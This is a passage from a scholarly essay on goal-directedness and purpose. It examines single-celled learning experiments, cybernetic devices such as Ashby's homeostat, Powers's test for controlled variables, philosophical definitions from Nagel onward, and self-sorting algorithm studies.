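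Donald Jensen objected that bacteria left in the water could be attracting the cells. Gelber replied that she routinely stirred the culture between trials. Katz and Deterline then repeated her result, but the response to the wire disappeared when they stirred vigorously after the last training trial. The psychologist James McConnell remarked that even a well-trained rat might not run its maze just after being shaken.

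Gershman and colleagues reply instead that stirring spreads the food everywhere, so the wire stops predicting it, and that animals also lose a conditioned response when the signal stops being informative. They conclude that Gelber's experiments were convincing, which seems too strong. Animals usually need repeated experience to unlearn a signal, but here there was only one stirring, and leftover bacteria would explain the result just as well.

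A 1979 experiment by Hennessey and colleagues had a better control. They paired a vibration with an unpleasant stimulus, and *Paramecium* learned to avoid the vibration. The learning disappeared when the two came at unrelated times, as expected if the cells were responding to the pairing. Scientific American's *Can a Cell Remember?* notes that other attempts with shock or heat found no association.

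Loy, Carnero-Sierra and colleagues (2021), in *Where Association Ends*, reviewed the experiments on *Paramecium* and *Physarum* and found no adequate evidence of associative learning in single-celled organisms, despite more than a century of attempts to show it. They did find growing evidence of it in many groups of invertebrates, so they did not limit learning to animals with large brains.

Some of the newer evidence comes from amoebae, which normally crawl towards the cathode in an electric field. The Transmitter's *Cognition in brainless organisms is redefining what it means to learn* describes a 2021 experiment in which researchers placed attractive peptides at the opposite electrode. Amoebae of three species began to move towards it, and they still did so later in a field with no peptides. This comes closer to a new means than anything *Stentor roeseli* does under irritation, because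 the amoebae moved against their usual tendency after experience had rewarded it.

In 2026 Gershman and others reported associative learning in *S. coeruleus*, the species that had misled Reynierse and Walsh. According to Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff*, the experimenters gave the cells a weak tap, which normally made few of them contract, followed one second later by a strong one, and repeated the pair every 45 seconds. Over the first ten or so pairs, the cells contracted more at the weak tap, and then the response faded. The rise is consistent with the cells associating the two taps, but a strong tap might also make a cell more likely to contract at any tap. Giving other cells the same taps unpaired, as Hennessey had done in 1979, can distinguish the two explanations.

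The disagreement is partly about method. The programme for an Edinburgh workshop in November 2026, on McGivernLab's *Events* page, lists Loy and Wallace Marshall, who studies habituation in *Stentor*. According to the programme, it is unresolved whether tests developed for animals carry over straightforwardly to microbes. A test that suits a rat may miss what a cell can learn, or give a false positive when only the water around the cell has changed.

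Anticipation would be stronger evidence than another change of tactics, because the cell would be responding to something that hasn't happened yet. Scientific American recounts a 2008 experiment in which *Physarum* learned to anticipate regular puffs of cold air. *Anticipation of periodic events influences cell motility in amoeba proteus* (Mueller, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports anticipation in an amoeba too. Neither cell needs an idea of the next event, since an internal rhythm that synchronizes with the disturbances could produce the same timing.

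## Machines that correct their own course

Some machines of James's time already corrected their own errors, although he thought that machines, unlike brains, could not make up for damage. In 1788 James Watt invented a governor for steam engines, a pair of metal balls on a spinning shaft. When the engine sped up, the balls swung outward and reduced the flow of steam. When a heavy load slowed the engine, they sank and let more steam in, so it kept nearly the same speed without anyone attending to it. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter of Gary Cziko's book *The Things We Do*, traces the principle back to a water clock that Ktesibios, a barber and mechanic in Alexandria, built in the third century BC.

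These machines use negative feedback, in which the gap between the present state and a target drives action that shrinks the gap. Suppose a machine is steering towards a light and points 10 degrees too far to the right. If each correction removes half the error, the error falls to 5 degrees, then 2.5, then 1.25. In general, if each correction is *g* times the current error, the next error is (1 − *g*) times the current one, so the error shrinks as long as *g* is between 0 and 2. If *g* is 2.5, the machine overshoots to 15 degrees left, then 22.5 degrees right, and its swings keep widening until it misses the light.

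### Purpose as the correction of error

Negative feedback became part of the argument about purpose during the Second World War. Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow were trying to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. They wrote up the wider idea with Arturo Rosenblueth, a Mexican physiologist who had worked with Walter Cannon at Harvard.

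In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow defined behaviour as any change in a thing relative to its surroundings, and deliberately ignored the thing's internal structure. They then repeatedly divided behaviour in two.

| Division | One side | The other side |
|---|---|---|
| Active or passive | A torpedo under its own power | A thrown object; a soaring bird |
| Purposeful or random | A torpedo that seeks its target | A roulette wheel |
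| With or without feedback | A machine that steers by a light as it moves | A snake whose strike is too fast to correct |
| Predictive or not | A cat that runs to where the mouse is going to be | A bloodhound on a trail |

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines behaviour as purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else. A clock's designer has a purpose, but the clock's own movement doesn't work towards a final condition. A gun can be used for a purpose, but it can also be fired at random. A target-seeking torpedo is different because signals from the target keep changing its course, and the paper calls its purpose intrinsic.

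They admitted that this definition was "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", and they were not quite consistent about feedback. Their scheme includes purposeful behaviour without feedback, such as the snake's strike, yet they also wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require feedback. These statements are consistent only if the snake's look at the frog before the strike counts as a signal from the goal. Their narrower term "teleological" is much clearer, covering only behaviour that depends on the difference between the present state and the final one. The error that drives such behaviour exists in the present, so no future cause is needed.

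Rosenblueth and colleagues' best evidence that the same analysis applies to animals was medical. A patient with a damaged cerebellum may look normal at rest, but when he carries a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. A machine that overcorrects does the same, and they suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement. They also observed that a person who picks up a glass chooses a purpose, not a set of muscle contractions. James would have agreed, but this doesn't show that they had him in mind.

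Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow concluded that the broad classes of behaviour are the same in machines and organisms, even though machines are made mostly of metal and organisms mostly of colloids. Their definition of purposeful behaviour is therefore independent of substrate, more explicitly than anything in James's chapter.

But the torpedo doesn't do everything that James's Romeo does. Unlike the iron filings, it can keep changing its path as the ship turns. But if there is a breakwater in the way, a torpedo that only steers towards the ship will run into it, much as the filings press against the card. Negative feedback lets a machine adjust its path towards a fixed end, but doesn't by itself provide another method when the first one stops working.

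### Does the definition admit too much?

The philosopher Richard Taylor criticized the paper in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), after Wiener's book *Cybernetics* (1948) had made its ideas famous. He thought the paper's definitions were far too broad. If behaviour is any change relative to the surroundings, he pointed out, then an object that stays still while others move around it is behaving.

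His more serious doubt was whether anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate object without tacitly bringing in human purposes. A clockwork toy that runs off a table has its own source of energy and finishes in a definite spatial relation to the floor. The 1943 definition of purposeful behaviour excludes the toy only if observers decline to interpret the floor as its goal. The narrower definition does better, excluding the toy because no signal from the floor steers it.

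Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complaining that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in the paper. Cziko quotes an example from their reply, in which a car follows a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis if mechanical sense organs and controls, rather than a human being, steered the car.

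The example is persuasive about drivers, but it assumes that the purpose is clear, which Taylor had questioned. Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, supplies a condition that would help. To conclude that a car is self-driving, an observer has to see it reach its destination from many starting points and in varying traffic, because a single trip isn't enough evidence. Likewise, one collision doesn't show that a car was hunting a pedestrian, but if the car turns whenever he turns, its behavior is hard to explain in any other way.

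In a rejoinder, Taylor granted that the two had clarified their view, then offered his own. He held that purposeful behaviour requires a desire for some future state and a belief that the behaviour will bring it about, though the agent need not be aware of either. A man whose chair collapses believed that it would hold, even if he never thought about it. This definition restores the agent's idea of the end, which modern users of James's proposal drop, and it may well be closer to what people ordinarily mean by purpose. But an observer can't see whether the car has a belief, so the definition is of little use for sorting unfamiliar systems, which is what the 1943 paper was for.

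### Ashby's homeostat

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine that could replace a method of correction that failed. In *Design for a Brain* (1952) he began with *essential variables*, his term for the quantities that an animal must keep within limits to live. A fall in a man's systolic blood pressure from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30 will soon kill him, whereas cutting his hair from four inches to one puts him in no danger. Ashby called behaviour adaptive if it keeps the essential variables within their limits.

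The machine, the homeostat, had four identical units. It worked as follows.

1. Each unit carried a pivoted magnet on top. The magnet's angle from its central position was the quantity to keep within limits.
2. A wire on the magnet dipped into a trough of water with an electrode at each end, so the unit put out a current roughly in proportion to the angle.
3. That current went to the other three units, where it passed through coils and turned their magnets. Every magnet therefore pushed every other, and the effects of its own movement came back to it.
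4. Each connection had a direction and a strength. With some settings the magnets returned to the centre after a push, and with others they swung away faster and faster.
5. If a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closed and a rotary switch moved that unit to another group of settings. It went on stepping until the magnet came back.

Each switch had 25 positions, so the four together had 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. Ashby took the values from a published table of random numbers, so he had not arranged for any position to solve a particular problem.

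He first tried one unit whose output fed back into itself. When he nudged the magnet, it returned to the centre. He then reversed the connection, so that any deviation increased itself, and the magnet moved away from the centre until it passed the limit. The switch moved one step, to a setting that happened to bring the magnet back. When he reversed the connection again, the first three new settings failed and the fourth worked. Neither result requires foresight to explain, because any setting of the right sign would work here. If about half the settings had the right sign, the average search would take two steps, and one search in eight would take four or more.

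A trial with three units in a ring shows the switch's effect more clearly. Ashby fixed one connection, controlled another by hand and let the switch set the third. In the table, "same" means that the second magnet moved in the same direction as the first.

| Connection | At first | After Ashby's reversal | After the switch had moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 to unit 2 (switch) | Same | Same | Opposite |
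| Unit 2 to unit 3 (hand) | Same | Opposite | Opposite |
| Unit 3 to unit 1 (fixed) | Opposite | Opposite | Opposite |
| Effect on unit 1 of its own movement | Opposes it | Adds to it | Opposes it |

The ring can be stable only if it has an odd number of "opposite" connections and the connections have suitable strengths. Ashby's reversal of one connection made the number even, and the switch made it odd again by changing a different connection.

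He also tied two of the machine's magnets together with a light glass fibre, a problem nobody had thought of when he designed it. The system became unstable, and the switches moved until it was stable again. When he gently lifted the fibre away, the system became unstable once more, because the new settings worked only while the magnets were tied together.

A thermostat can't do any of this, because it copes with cold weather, open windows and a crowd of guests only by turning the same heater up or down. If someone reverses one of its connections, it keeps heating a room that is already too hot. Ashby made the same comparison between the homeostat and an ordinary automatic pilot. If its connection to the ailerons were reversed, the automatic pilot would make a slight roll worse "to the very end". A homeostat in its place would make the roll worse only until the deviation triggered its switches.

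Ashby called this property *ultrastability*. A stable system returns to its resting state after a disturbance. An ultrastable system also changes its own rules of response whenever they let a variable reach its limit, and keeps the first set of rules that holds the variables within their limits. In effect it has two feedback loops, one that corrects the deviation and one that replaces the method of correction. The second loop searches blindly, because the new rules are no better on average than the old ones. Ashby later argued that with many interacting variables this search could take far too long unless the system can keep partial successes.

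Ashby thought that animals adapt in the same way as the homeostat, and his first example was the single-celled *Stentor*, for which he quoted Jennings at length. Later evidence only partly supports him. Like the homeostat, the cell keeps changing its response while the irritation continues. But Dexter and colleagues found that mild responses usually come before contractions. This order suggests that evolution arranged the cell's responses, whereas Ashby used random numbers for the homeostat.

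The homeostat also makes a detour seem like weaker evidence of intelligence. Ashby described a stable system in which a variable has to move away from its resting value before it can return, because the machine's construction rules out the direct route. An observer who took the machine for a living thing might admire its cleverness and credit it with foresight. Ashby considered it reasonable to say both that the machine blindly obeys the laws of its nature and that it shows "a rudimentary skill in getting back to its resting state".

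The five questions are easier to answer for the homeostat than for any animal, because Ashby published the wiring diagram. The fixed end, which Ashby chose, is to keep four magnets within 45 degrees of the centre. When a reversed connection or a glass fibre blocked the usual path, the new means was another set of connections. Ashby built in the search and the possible settings, but not which setting would solve which problem, so the homeostat's response was less prepared in advance than that of the frog's spinal cord. A simpler account fully explains the behaviour, since a switch steps at random until the magnets stay within range.

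This last answer creates a difficulty for James's criterion. The homeostat succeeds as the frog under the jar would if it only thrashed about at random. It reaches the same end by different means when conditions change, so it passes the test. Someone who accepts the criterion has to grant the machine a very small share of mind or require more than success by blind trial, such as improvement with practice. The homeostat would fail that requirement. It keeps a setting that works but no record of earlier ones that worked, so if Ashby reversed the same connection every day, it would start its search afresh each time.

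Even with a diagram, a system's end may also depend on who identifies it. Ashby sometimes treated one unit as the organism and the others as its environment, but acknowledged that this division is partly arbitrary. If a mechanic with an artificial arm is repairing an engine, the arm may count as part of the mechanic or as part of the machinery he is struggling with. Samengo goes further, arguing that whether a system has a goal at all depends on where the observer draws its borders. In her example, a tiny demon guards the door between two chambers of gas and lets molecules through in only one direction. An observer who leaves the demon out of the system sees a gas that always gathers on the left, wherever its molecules started, and can reasonably describe it as seeking to shrink, while one who includes the demon and its memory sees no such goal.

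### Testing what a system controls

William Powers, an American who brought control engineering into psychology, had an experimental method for choosing between proposed goals. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (1978), he placed himself between B. F. Skinner, who saw organisms as mechanisms influenced by outside forces, and Abraham Maslow, who wrote about "metamotivations". Powers believed that inner purposes are real and that an experimenter can measure them.

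His test begins with a guess about which variable the system is controlling. The experimenter disturbs that variable in a way that would have a known effect if nothing opposed it. If the variable moves about as far as expected, the guess was wrong. If it hardly moves because the system's actions have cancelled the disturbance, the guess may be right.

Take a car in a gusty crosswind. Let *d* be how far the wind alone would have pushed the car sideways at a given moment, and *a* how far the steering alone would have moved it. The position that an observer sees is

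observed state = action + disturbance, or *o* = *a* + *d*.

Suppose the wind's effect has a variance of 50 and the steering's effect a variance of 48, both in square centimetres. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.) The variance of a sum is

Var(*o*) = Var(*a*) + Var(*d*) + 2 Cov(*a*, *d*),

where the covariance, the last term, measures how far the two vary together. If the driver steered without regard to the wind, the covariance would be zero and the car's position would have a variance of 48 + 50 = 98. The observed variance is 2. The covariance must therefore be −48, which gives a correlation of −48/√(48 × 50), or about −0.98. The steering is almost a mirror image of the wind.

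The standard deviation of the car's position around its average path is about 1.4 centimetres. It would have been about 7 centimetres with the wheel held still and about 10 with steering that ignored the wind, so a lot of activity does not by itself indicate control.

With the same figures, the covariance between the steering and the car's position is 48 − 48 = 0. An experimenter who looked for the driver's purpose by correlating the two would find no relation, because the driver steers so well, and could easily miss the control. The steering does correlate with the wind, which the driver may not even be able to feel.

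This answers a good part of Taylor's complaint. The experimenter still has to propose the goal, but the result can now prove the proposal wrong. To test whether the floor is the clockwork toy's goal, the experimenter can move the floor or put something in the toy's way and see whether the toy compensates, without having to think about human purposes.

Several variables may pass the test together if they are correlated. On a straight road of constant width, a driver who keeps a fixed distance from the kerb also keeps a fixed distance from the centre line, so both distances have the same low variance. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to find a disturbance that affects one and not the other, such as a stretch where the lane widens. Sergio and Ostry did something similar when they showed that the wiping frog aims in only one direction. Even then, the test compares only the variables someone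 has thought of.

Resistance to a disturbance can also come from plain physics, as with Ashby's pendulum, which opposes every push. Powers therefore wanted the experimenter to find out how the system senses the variable and to check that control fails when something blocks the sensing.

Powers's test detects a fixed end but does not show whether the means can vary, so an ordinary thermostat passes it. To apply James's criterion, the experimenter has to run the test, disable the method the system used to cancel the disturbance, and run the test again. After a reversal, a thermostat keeps failing the second test, while the homeostat fails at first and then passes.

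### How much of this came from James?

Cybernetics, Wiener's name for the study of control in animals and machines, closely resembles James's passage on ends and means, but the documents don't show that James was a source. The 1943 paper doesn't mention him and has no list of references. Ashby's book cites the 1943 paper and Jennings, but its index has no entry for James.

Ashby quoted William McDougall, a British psychologist, on the difference between a billiard ball and a guinea pig. The ball stays where someone puts it, but the guinea pig runs back to its hole. If an obstacle is in the way, the animal tries to get round or over it, "restlessly persisting until it achieves its end" or runs out of energy. This is very close to James's frog, even to the word "restlessly", and McDougall may well have had the frog in mind. He was describing what sets living behaviour apart, but Ashby remarked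 that McDougall could hardly have chosen a clearer example of stability, which machines have too.

Powers also named McDougall, Tolman, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow among those who had tried to deal with inner purposes. He did not list James, but he is loosely connected to him through Tolman and James's student Perry.

Perry also discussed self-correcting machines long before Wiener did. Cziko credits Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) with the first clear link between animal behaviour and engineers' feedback systems, but Taylor noticed in 1950 that Perry had examined virtually the same thesis in 1917, with some of the same examples. In *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, Perry wrote that a house with a furnace and a thermostat really does tend to maintain its temperature. He summed up all such cases as E + R = C, meaning that the effect of the environment plus the response equals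 a constant. Powers uses the same equation for an observed state that does not change.

Perry saw no absolute reason to deny such a machine a purpose, but he preferred to reserve the word for a stricter sense. The thermostat responds because the room has cooled, and the constant temperature is only a description of how the two effects add up. He thought purpose in the stricter sense requires a response to occur *because of its result*, and he looked for that in adjustment that the agent can modify. The homeostat partly meets this requirement. Each movement of a magnet is as automatic as a thermostat's response, but a setting stays in place only because of its results.

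But Perry's article doesn't cite James, and nothing in the 1943 paper shows that its authors had read Perry. The cyberneticians' ideas therefore mostly just resemble James's, and later writers joined the two into a tradition. Cziko's *Without Miracles* quotes James's passage about the frog and draws on Powers's theory, while Pezzulo and Levin combine the sentence attributed to James with a definition of a goal from cybernetics.

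## A marble in a bowl and a program that sorts itself

A definition that includes thermostats may be too broad, and philosophers often test it on a marble in a bowl. Hardly anyone thinks the marble is trying to get to the bottom. Yet it has *plasticity* (reaching the same end from different starting points or by different routes), because it ends up at the bottom wherever someone releases it. It also has *persistence* (returning to that end after a disturbance), because it rolls back after a nudge.

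The marble fails James's obstacle test. If someone glues a ridge across the slope, the marble stops behind it, as the iron filings stop at the card. It can take many paths to the bottom, but its only means of getting there is rolling downhill. But several twentieth-century definitions relied on persistence and plasticity without requiring an obstacle, so they needed another way to exclude the marble.

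### Nagel's extra condition

The biologist Gerd Sommerhoff proposed the idea of *directive correlation* in *Analytical Biology* (1950). A response is directively correlated with its circumstances if one earlier event affects both, and the two would still have combined to produce the goal if that event had been different. For example, an aircraft's turn changes both where the aircraft will be and where an automatic gun points. If the gun works, its shell hits, and it would also have hit if the aircraft had turned the other way.

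The philosopher Richard Braithwaite made plasticity the distinguishing feature in *Scientific Explanation* (1953). *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea, 2020) classes both accounts as behavioural and notes a recurring complaint that such definitions cover too much. The marble is plastic in Braithwaite's sense, since it reaches the bottom from every part of the bowl.

Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science at Columbia University, wanted a definition of goal-directed processes that covered people, tadpoles and machines but not marbles. His example was the regulation of water in the body. Blood stays about 90% water because some parts of the body compensate for changes in others. Following Sommerhoff, Nagel added a condition called orthogonality. *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* (Suppes, 2012) explains this as the condition that no known law of nature rigidly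 connects the variables involved. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) calls the condition "somewhat obscure".

For a marble near the bottom of a round bowl, the force that pushes it back is roughly

*F* = −*mgx*/*r*,

where *m* is the marble's mass, *g* the strength of gravity, *x* its distance from the centre and *r* the radius of the bowl's curve. Once someone has chosen the marble and the bowl, *x* fixes *F*. Nobody can put the marble two centimetres from the centre and give it the force that belongs to one centimetre. In a house with a thermostat, by contrast, the temperature and the heater's output can vary separately. The laws of physics allow a cold room with the heater off, as anyone can confirm by pulling out the plug, and only the wiring makes the heater come on when the room is cold. Nagel's condition therefore admits the thermostat and excludes the marble.

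If someone turns the bowl over, the same displacement produces a force away from the centre, so the link between *x* and *F* depends on the bowl's shape, much as the thermostat's response depends on its wiring. Nagel's exclusion therefore holds if the observer treats the bowl as a fixed condition but may fail if its shape counts as a variable, which is another case of Samengo's problem of borders.

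Under Nagel's condition, whether a system has a goal also depends on the state of science, and Suppes says Nagel accepted this. In *The Structure of Science* (1961), Nagel recalled that before Newton people regarded even falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed, and that better physics had led people to reclassify some systems. On this view, a system can lose its goal because somebody has discovered a law, even though its behaviour hasn't changed, which is awkward for anyone who hopes to identify goals from behaviour alone.

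Okasha makes a more basic objection. Nagel and the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr both assumed they already knew which processes were goal-directed, apart from a few hard cases, and tested their definitions against those judgments. Okasha doubts that the processes they counted as goal-directed form an objective natural category. The doubt seems justified at least for the marble, since Nagel added his condition to exclude such cases.

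Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, accept that goal-directedness is widespread but divide it into kinds. They reserve the more sophisticated kind for systems that can model the results of actions they have not yet taken, so that "you and I can have 'goals', but the weather cannot". They criticize Levin for treating goal-directedness as much the same at every scale, from cells to people. Their division would put the marble and the thermostat well below Romeo, but only by restoring something like the idea of an unrealized end that James attributed to intelligent agents.

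### Missing goals and multiple goals

In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler pointed out that people have searched for the philosopher's stone and the Holy Grail. Neither exists, so no signal from either could have corrected the searchers' course. Douglas Ehring later raised a related difficulty for Nagel, who required a goal-directed system to be able to reach its goal and so ruled out impossible goals.

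A defender of feedback can reply that the signal need not come from the goal. A thermostat set to 25 °C in a draughty barn may keep the heater on all winter, even if the barn has never been that warm, because it compares the present temperature with the setting on its dial. An alchemist can also compare each stone with a description. This reply works, but it requires the system to store a target, which the reduced version of James's criterion doesn't require.

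Scheffler's other objection was that behaviour can be plastic with respect to several outcomes at once, so the definition doesn't determine which of them is the goal. Okasha discusses an example from the philosopher Larry Wright, in which freshwater plankton change their depth over the day and so keep the light around them fairly constant. Wright thought that this also kept their oxygen supply steady, while Okasha thinks it more likely helps them avoid predators. Wright's way of identifying the goal was to experiment with artificial light, the same approach as Powers's remedy for correlated variables. If the plankton follow a lamp even when it no longer leads them to oxygen or safety, they are controlling the light around them.

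### Scores for a bacterium, a person and a marble

Lee and McShea postponed the search for a definition and measured persistence and plasticity instead. Their formula for persistence is

*P* = (*G*/*N* − *R*)/(1 − *R*),

where *N* is the number of moves, *G* the number that bring the system closer to its goal, and *R* the share of moves that would do so by chance. *R* comes from a *null model*, an account of blind or chance behaviour against which to measure performance. A random mover scores about 0, and one that always approaches its goal scores 1.

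To measure plasticity, they plot each path's length against the straight-line distance from start to goal and fit a line with slope *S*. Plasticity is *Q* = 1/*S*. If every extra centimetre of distance adds two centimetres to the path, *Q* is 0.5.

They first used recordings of the bacterium *E. coli* in a channel where the concentration of an attractive chemical rose steadily towards one end. The bacteria swim straight, then tumble and set off in a random direction, and they swim for longer between tumbles when conditions are improving. In one stretch of the channel, 12,927 of 24,582 half-second moves (52.6%) went towards the chemical, against 50% by chance, so *P* is about 0.05. Most other stretches gave about 0.04.

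Lee and McShea then asked a person to move one finger along the lines of a 17-by-9 grid to find a heat source hidden under a metal plate. Over 40 runs, the person's persistence was between 0.39 and 0.48 within about ten centimetres of the source, where the heat was usually detectable. But the person's plasticity was only 0.18, while the bacteria scored 0.71 or 0.50, depending on where the researchers set the finishing line.

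These results do not show that bacteria are more plastic than people. The person spent much of each run out of range of the heat, with nothing to follow, and the bacterial figures include only bacteria that reached the line while the camera was recording. Lee and McShea reject the comparison because the two set-ups were so different. They conclude only that goal-directedness is a matter of degree and has at least two partly independent components.

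A marble in a bowl shows why these scores shouldn't be treated as a ranking of minds. If someone releases it at rest and stops counting when it first reaches the bottom, every move brings it closer to the bottom and its path is as short as the bowl allows, so both scores are 1. If the count continues while the marble swings from side to side, its persistence falls to nearly 0, because it spends about as long climbing as descending. Lee and McShea avoid this problem by offering their measures only for systems that people already agree are goal-directed.

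McShea has since gone further with the philosopher Gunnar Babcock. Their *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* (2024) argues that goal-directed things are small things inside large *fields* that guide them. A dung beetle rolling its ball away from rivals steers by the Milky Way, and a marble moves in a gravitational field. They count both as goal-directed, but the marble only slightly, because it has one level of structure, while the beetle has many, as well as parallel systems for finding food, mates and a way round obstacles.

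In *Elusive but everywhere*, an essay for Aeon, McShea and Babcock accept that even a falling rock is "minimally, negligibly, goal directed". They defend this by saying that goal-directedness comes in degrees and that including the rock brings biology closer to physics. This is at least consistent, and it avoids Nagel's trouble with laws. But their scale measures how a system is built, so it doesn't show whether the system can find another way to its goal. The verdict also still depends on which goal is chosen. In their 2024 paper, a thrown ball lacks persistence because it doesn't return to its path after a gust of wind, yet like the rock it reliably reaches the ground.

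### Numbers that sort themselves

The second borderline system is a computer program whose rules are completely known. In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) studied three standard algorithms for sorting numbers and looked for abilities that nobody had written into them. They meant the list of numbers as a very simple model of tissue that puts its organs in the right order. Their work belongs to *diverse intelligence*, a field that studies problem-solving in living, artificial and hybrid systems together.

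A sorting program normally has one controller that inspects the list and moves the numbers. Zhang and colleagues instead gave each number, which they called a cell, its own copy of a rule and let all the cells act in parallel.

- *Bubble sort*: a cell swaps with its left neighbour if its own value is smaller, or with its right neighbour if its own value is larger.
- *Insertion sort*: a cell swaps with its left neighbour if its own value is smaller, but only once everything to its left is in order.
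- *Selection sort*: a cell has a target position, at first the far left, and swaps with the cell there if its own value is smaller. Otherwise its target moves one place to the right.

The researchers described sorting as movement through a *problem space*, which consists of the states a system can be in, the moves between them, and the states that count as success. Here the states are the possible orders of the list, the moves are swaps, and success is ascending order. All three rules sorted lists of 100 numbers completely.

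They then added "frozen" cells to represent damaged tissue. A movable frozen cell never starts a swap, but other cells can move it. An immovable one stays where it is. The table gives the number of errors left at the end of a run, averaged over 100 runs. An error is a cell with a smaller value than the cell to its left.

| Frozen cells | Bubble, movable | Selection, movable | Bubble, immovable | Selection, immovable |
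|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.24 | 1.91 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 4.36 | 3.72 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 2.64 | 13.24 | 5.37 | 2.91 |

The self-sorting versions left fewer errors than the traditional ones. Zhang and colleagues emphasize that the rules contain no instructions for dealing with a frozen cell. But in bubble sort, either member of a misplaced pair can start the swap, so if one is frozen but movable, the other can still start it. One movable frozen cell should therefore leave no errors, and it left none. The figure of 2.64 errors with three frozen cells is harder to explain. Once the active cells have no swaps left to make, only adjacent frozen cells can be out of order, so three frozen cells should leave at most two errors. Perhaps some runs stopped early.

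The results for immovable cells also follow from the rules. Bubble sort swaps only neighbours, so an immovable cell works like a wall, and the numbers on each side are sorted separately. If there are *k* cells to its left, the largest of them ends up beside it, and the pair is out of order unless the immovable cell is larger than all *k*, which has a probability of 1/(*k* + 1). Averaged over the 100 possible positions, the chance of an error on the left is about 0.95, and it is the same on the right, for a total of about 1.90 errors. Zhang and colleagues measured 1.91. The same reasoning predicts about 3.67 errors for two immovable cells and 5.35 for three, close to the measured 3.72 and 5.37.

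Selection sort does much better here because its cells can swap at a distance. In one example, a frozen cell occupies the third position, so a cell with the value 3 goes to the fourth instead. With one immovable cell, the average of 1.0 errors is practically the minimum, since a cell stuck in the wrong place always leaves at least one. By James's test, bubble sort resembles the filings stopped by the card, because it doesn't get around the obstacle as selection sort does.

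### Does the list ever go backwards?

Zhang and colleagues' most striking claim is about *delayed gratification*, their term for temporarily moving away from a goal to get closer to it later. They measured progress by "sortedness", the percentage of cells in the right order relative to the cell on their left. If sortedness falls by 2 points and then rises by 3, the episode's score is (3 − 2)/2, or 0.5.

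A random process also moves backwards sometimes, so the researchers checked whether the score rose when frozen cells were in the way. For self-sorting bubble sort, the average rose from 0.24 with no frozen cells to 0.29, 0.32 and 0.37 with one, two and three. For insertion sort, it rose from 1.1 to 1.19. Selection sort showed no clear trend. The researchers concluded that bubble and insertion sort backtrack in response to defects, which iron filings can't do.

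The conclusion depends on how they measured distance from the goal. The list 2, 4, 1, 3 has one error, because 1 comes straight after 4. Bubble sort swaps those two and produces 2, 1, 4, 3, which has two errors, so by this measure the list is now further from sorted. If we instead count every pair in the wrong order, whether or not the two numbers are neighbours, the first list has three such pairs (2 and 1, 4 and 1, 4 and 3) and the second has two. Swapping two neighbours that are in the wrong order always removes exactly one such pair, with or without frozen cells.

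By this count, bubble and insertion sort never go backwards, and Zhang and colleagues' figures confirm it. A list of 100 numbers has 4,950 pairs, and in a random list about half are in the wrong order. A method that corrects one pair with every swap should need about 2,475 swaps. They measured averages of 2,448.8 swaps for bubble sort and 2,482.8 for insertion sort.

These two programs are therefore rather like the marble. If height stands for the number of misplaced pairs, they only move downhill, and an immovable cell acts as a ridge. The rise in the score with more frozen cells still needs an explanation, but it can't be a detour like the frog's, which takes the frog physically farther from the air. Selection sort does get past an immovable cell, but it is the only method whose score shows no clear trend.

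Zhang and colleagues also describe their cells as "purely open-loop with no feedback", since no step checks whether a swap has helped. That is true of the list as a whole. But each cell compares its value with another's before it moves, and each swap affects the next comparison, so there is very local feedback.

### Clusters nobody asked for

Because each cell had its own rule, one list could mix cells with different rules. Zhang and colleagues assigned the rules at random, and the mixed lists still sorted themselves completely. When they gave one group of cells the opposite goal, descending order, the list settled between the two orders, with a final sortedness of 38% to 74% depending on the mixture.

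In the mixtures with a shared goal, cells following the same rule clustered partway through the sort, though no cell could detect another's rule. The share of neighbours with the same rule rose from 0.5 to a peak, then returned to 0.5 once every number was in its place. As a control, the researchers gave the two groups different labels but identical rules.

| Mixture | Peak with different rules | Peak in the control |
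|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Bubble and insertion | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Selection and insertion | 0.69 | 0.57 |

The control matters because the highest point of any fluctuating series is above its average. The clustering looks large compared with 0.5, but it exceeds the control by 0.04 to 0.12.

Speed probably explains much of the clustering. Selection sort needs less than half as many swaps as the others, so its cells may reach their places first and gather there until the slower ones catch up. To test this, the researchers repeated the experiment with only ten different values, so that cells with equal values could stay clustered after sorting. Clusters lasted to the end in both mixtures that included selection sort, at 0.65 and 0.70, but not in the mixture of bubble and insertion sort, which are about equally fast. Zhang and colleagues accept that speed can explain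 the result.

They nevertheless write that such behaviours can "aim for" a particular level of clustering, which a peak in clustering doesn't show. To show it by Powers's standard, an experimenter would have to scatter the clusters partway through and check whether clustering returned to the same level, at a rate that the difference in speed could not explain.

### Whether such programs "might comply"

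The five questions give different results for the two systems:

| | Marble | Self-sorting list |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed end, and who identified it | The bottom of the bowl; an observer | Ascending order; the programmers |
| What blocked the usual path | A ridge | Frozen cells |
| New means | None | Bubble sort: an active neighbour makes the swap, but nothing gets past an immovable cell. Selection sort: a swap into another position |
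| Had evolution, training or design prepared it? | There was no new response to prepare | Yes, by design, though not for frozen cells in particular |
| Simpler account | It rolls downhill | Each cell applies its swapping rule |

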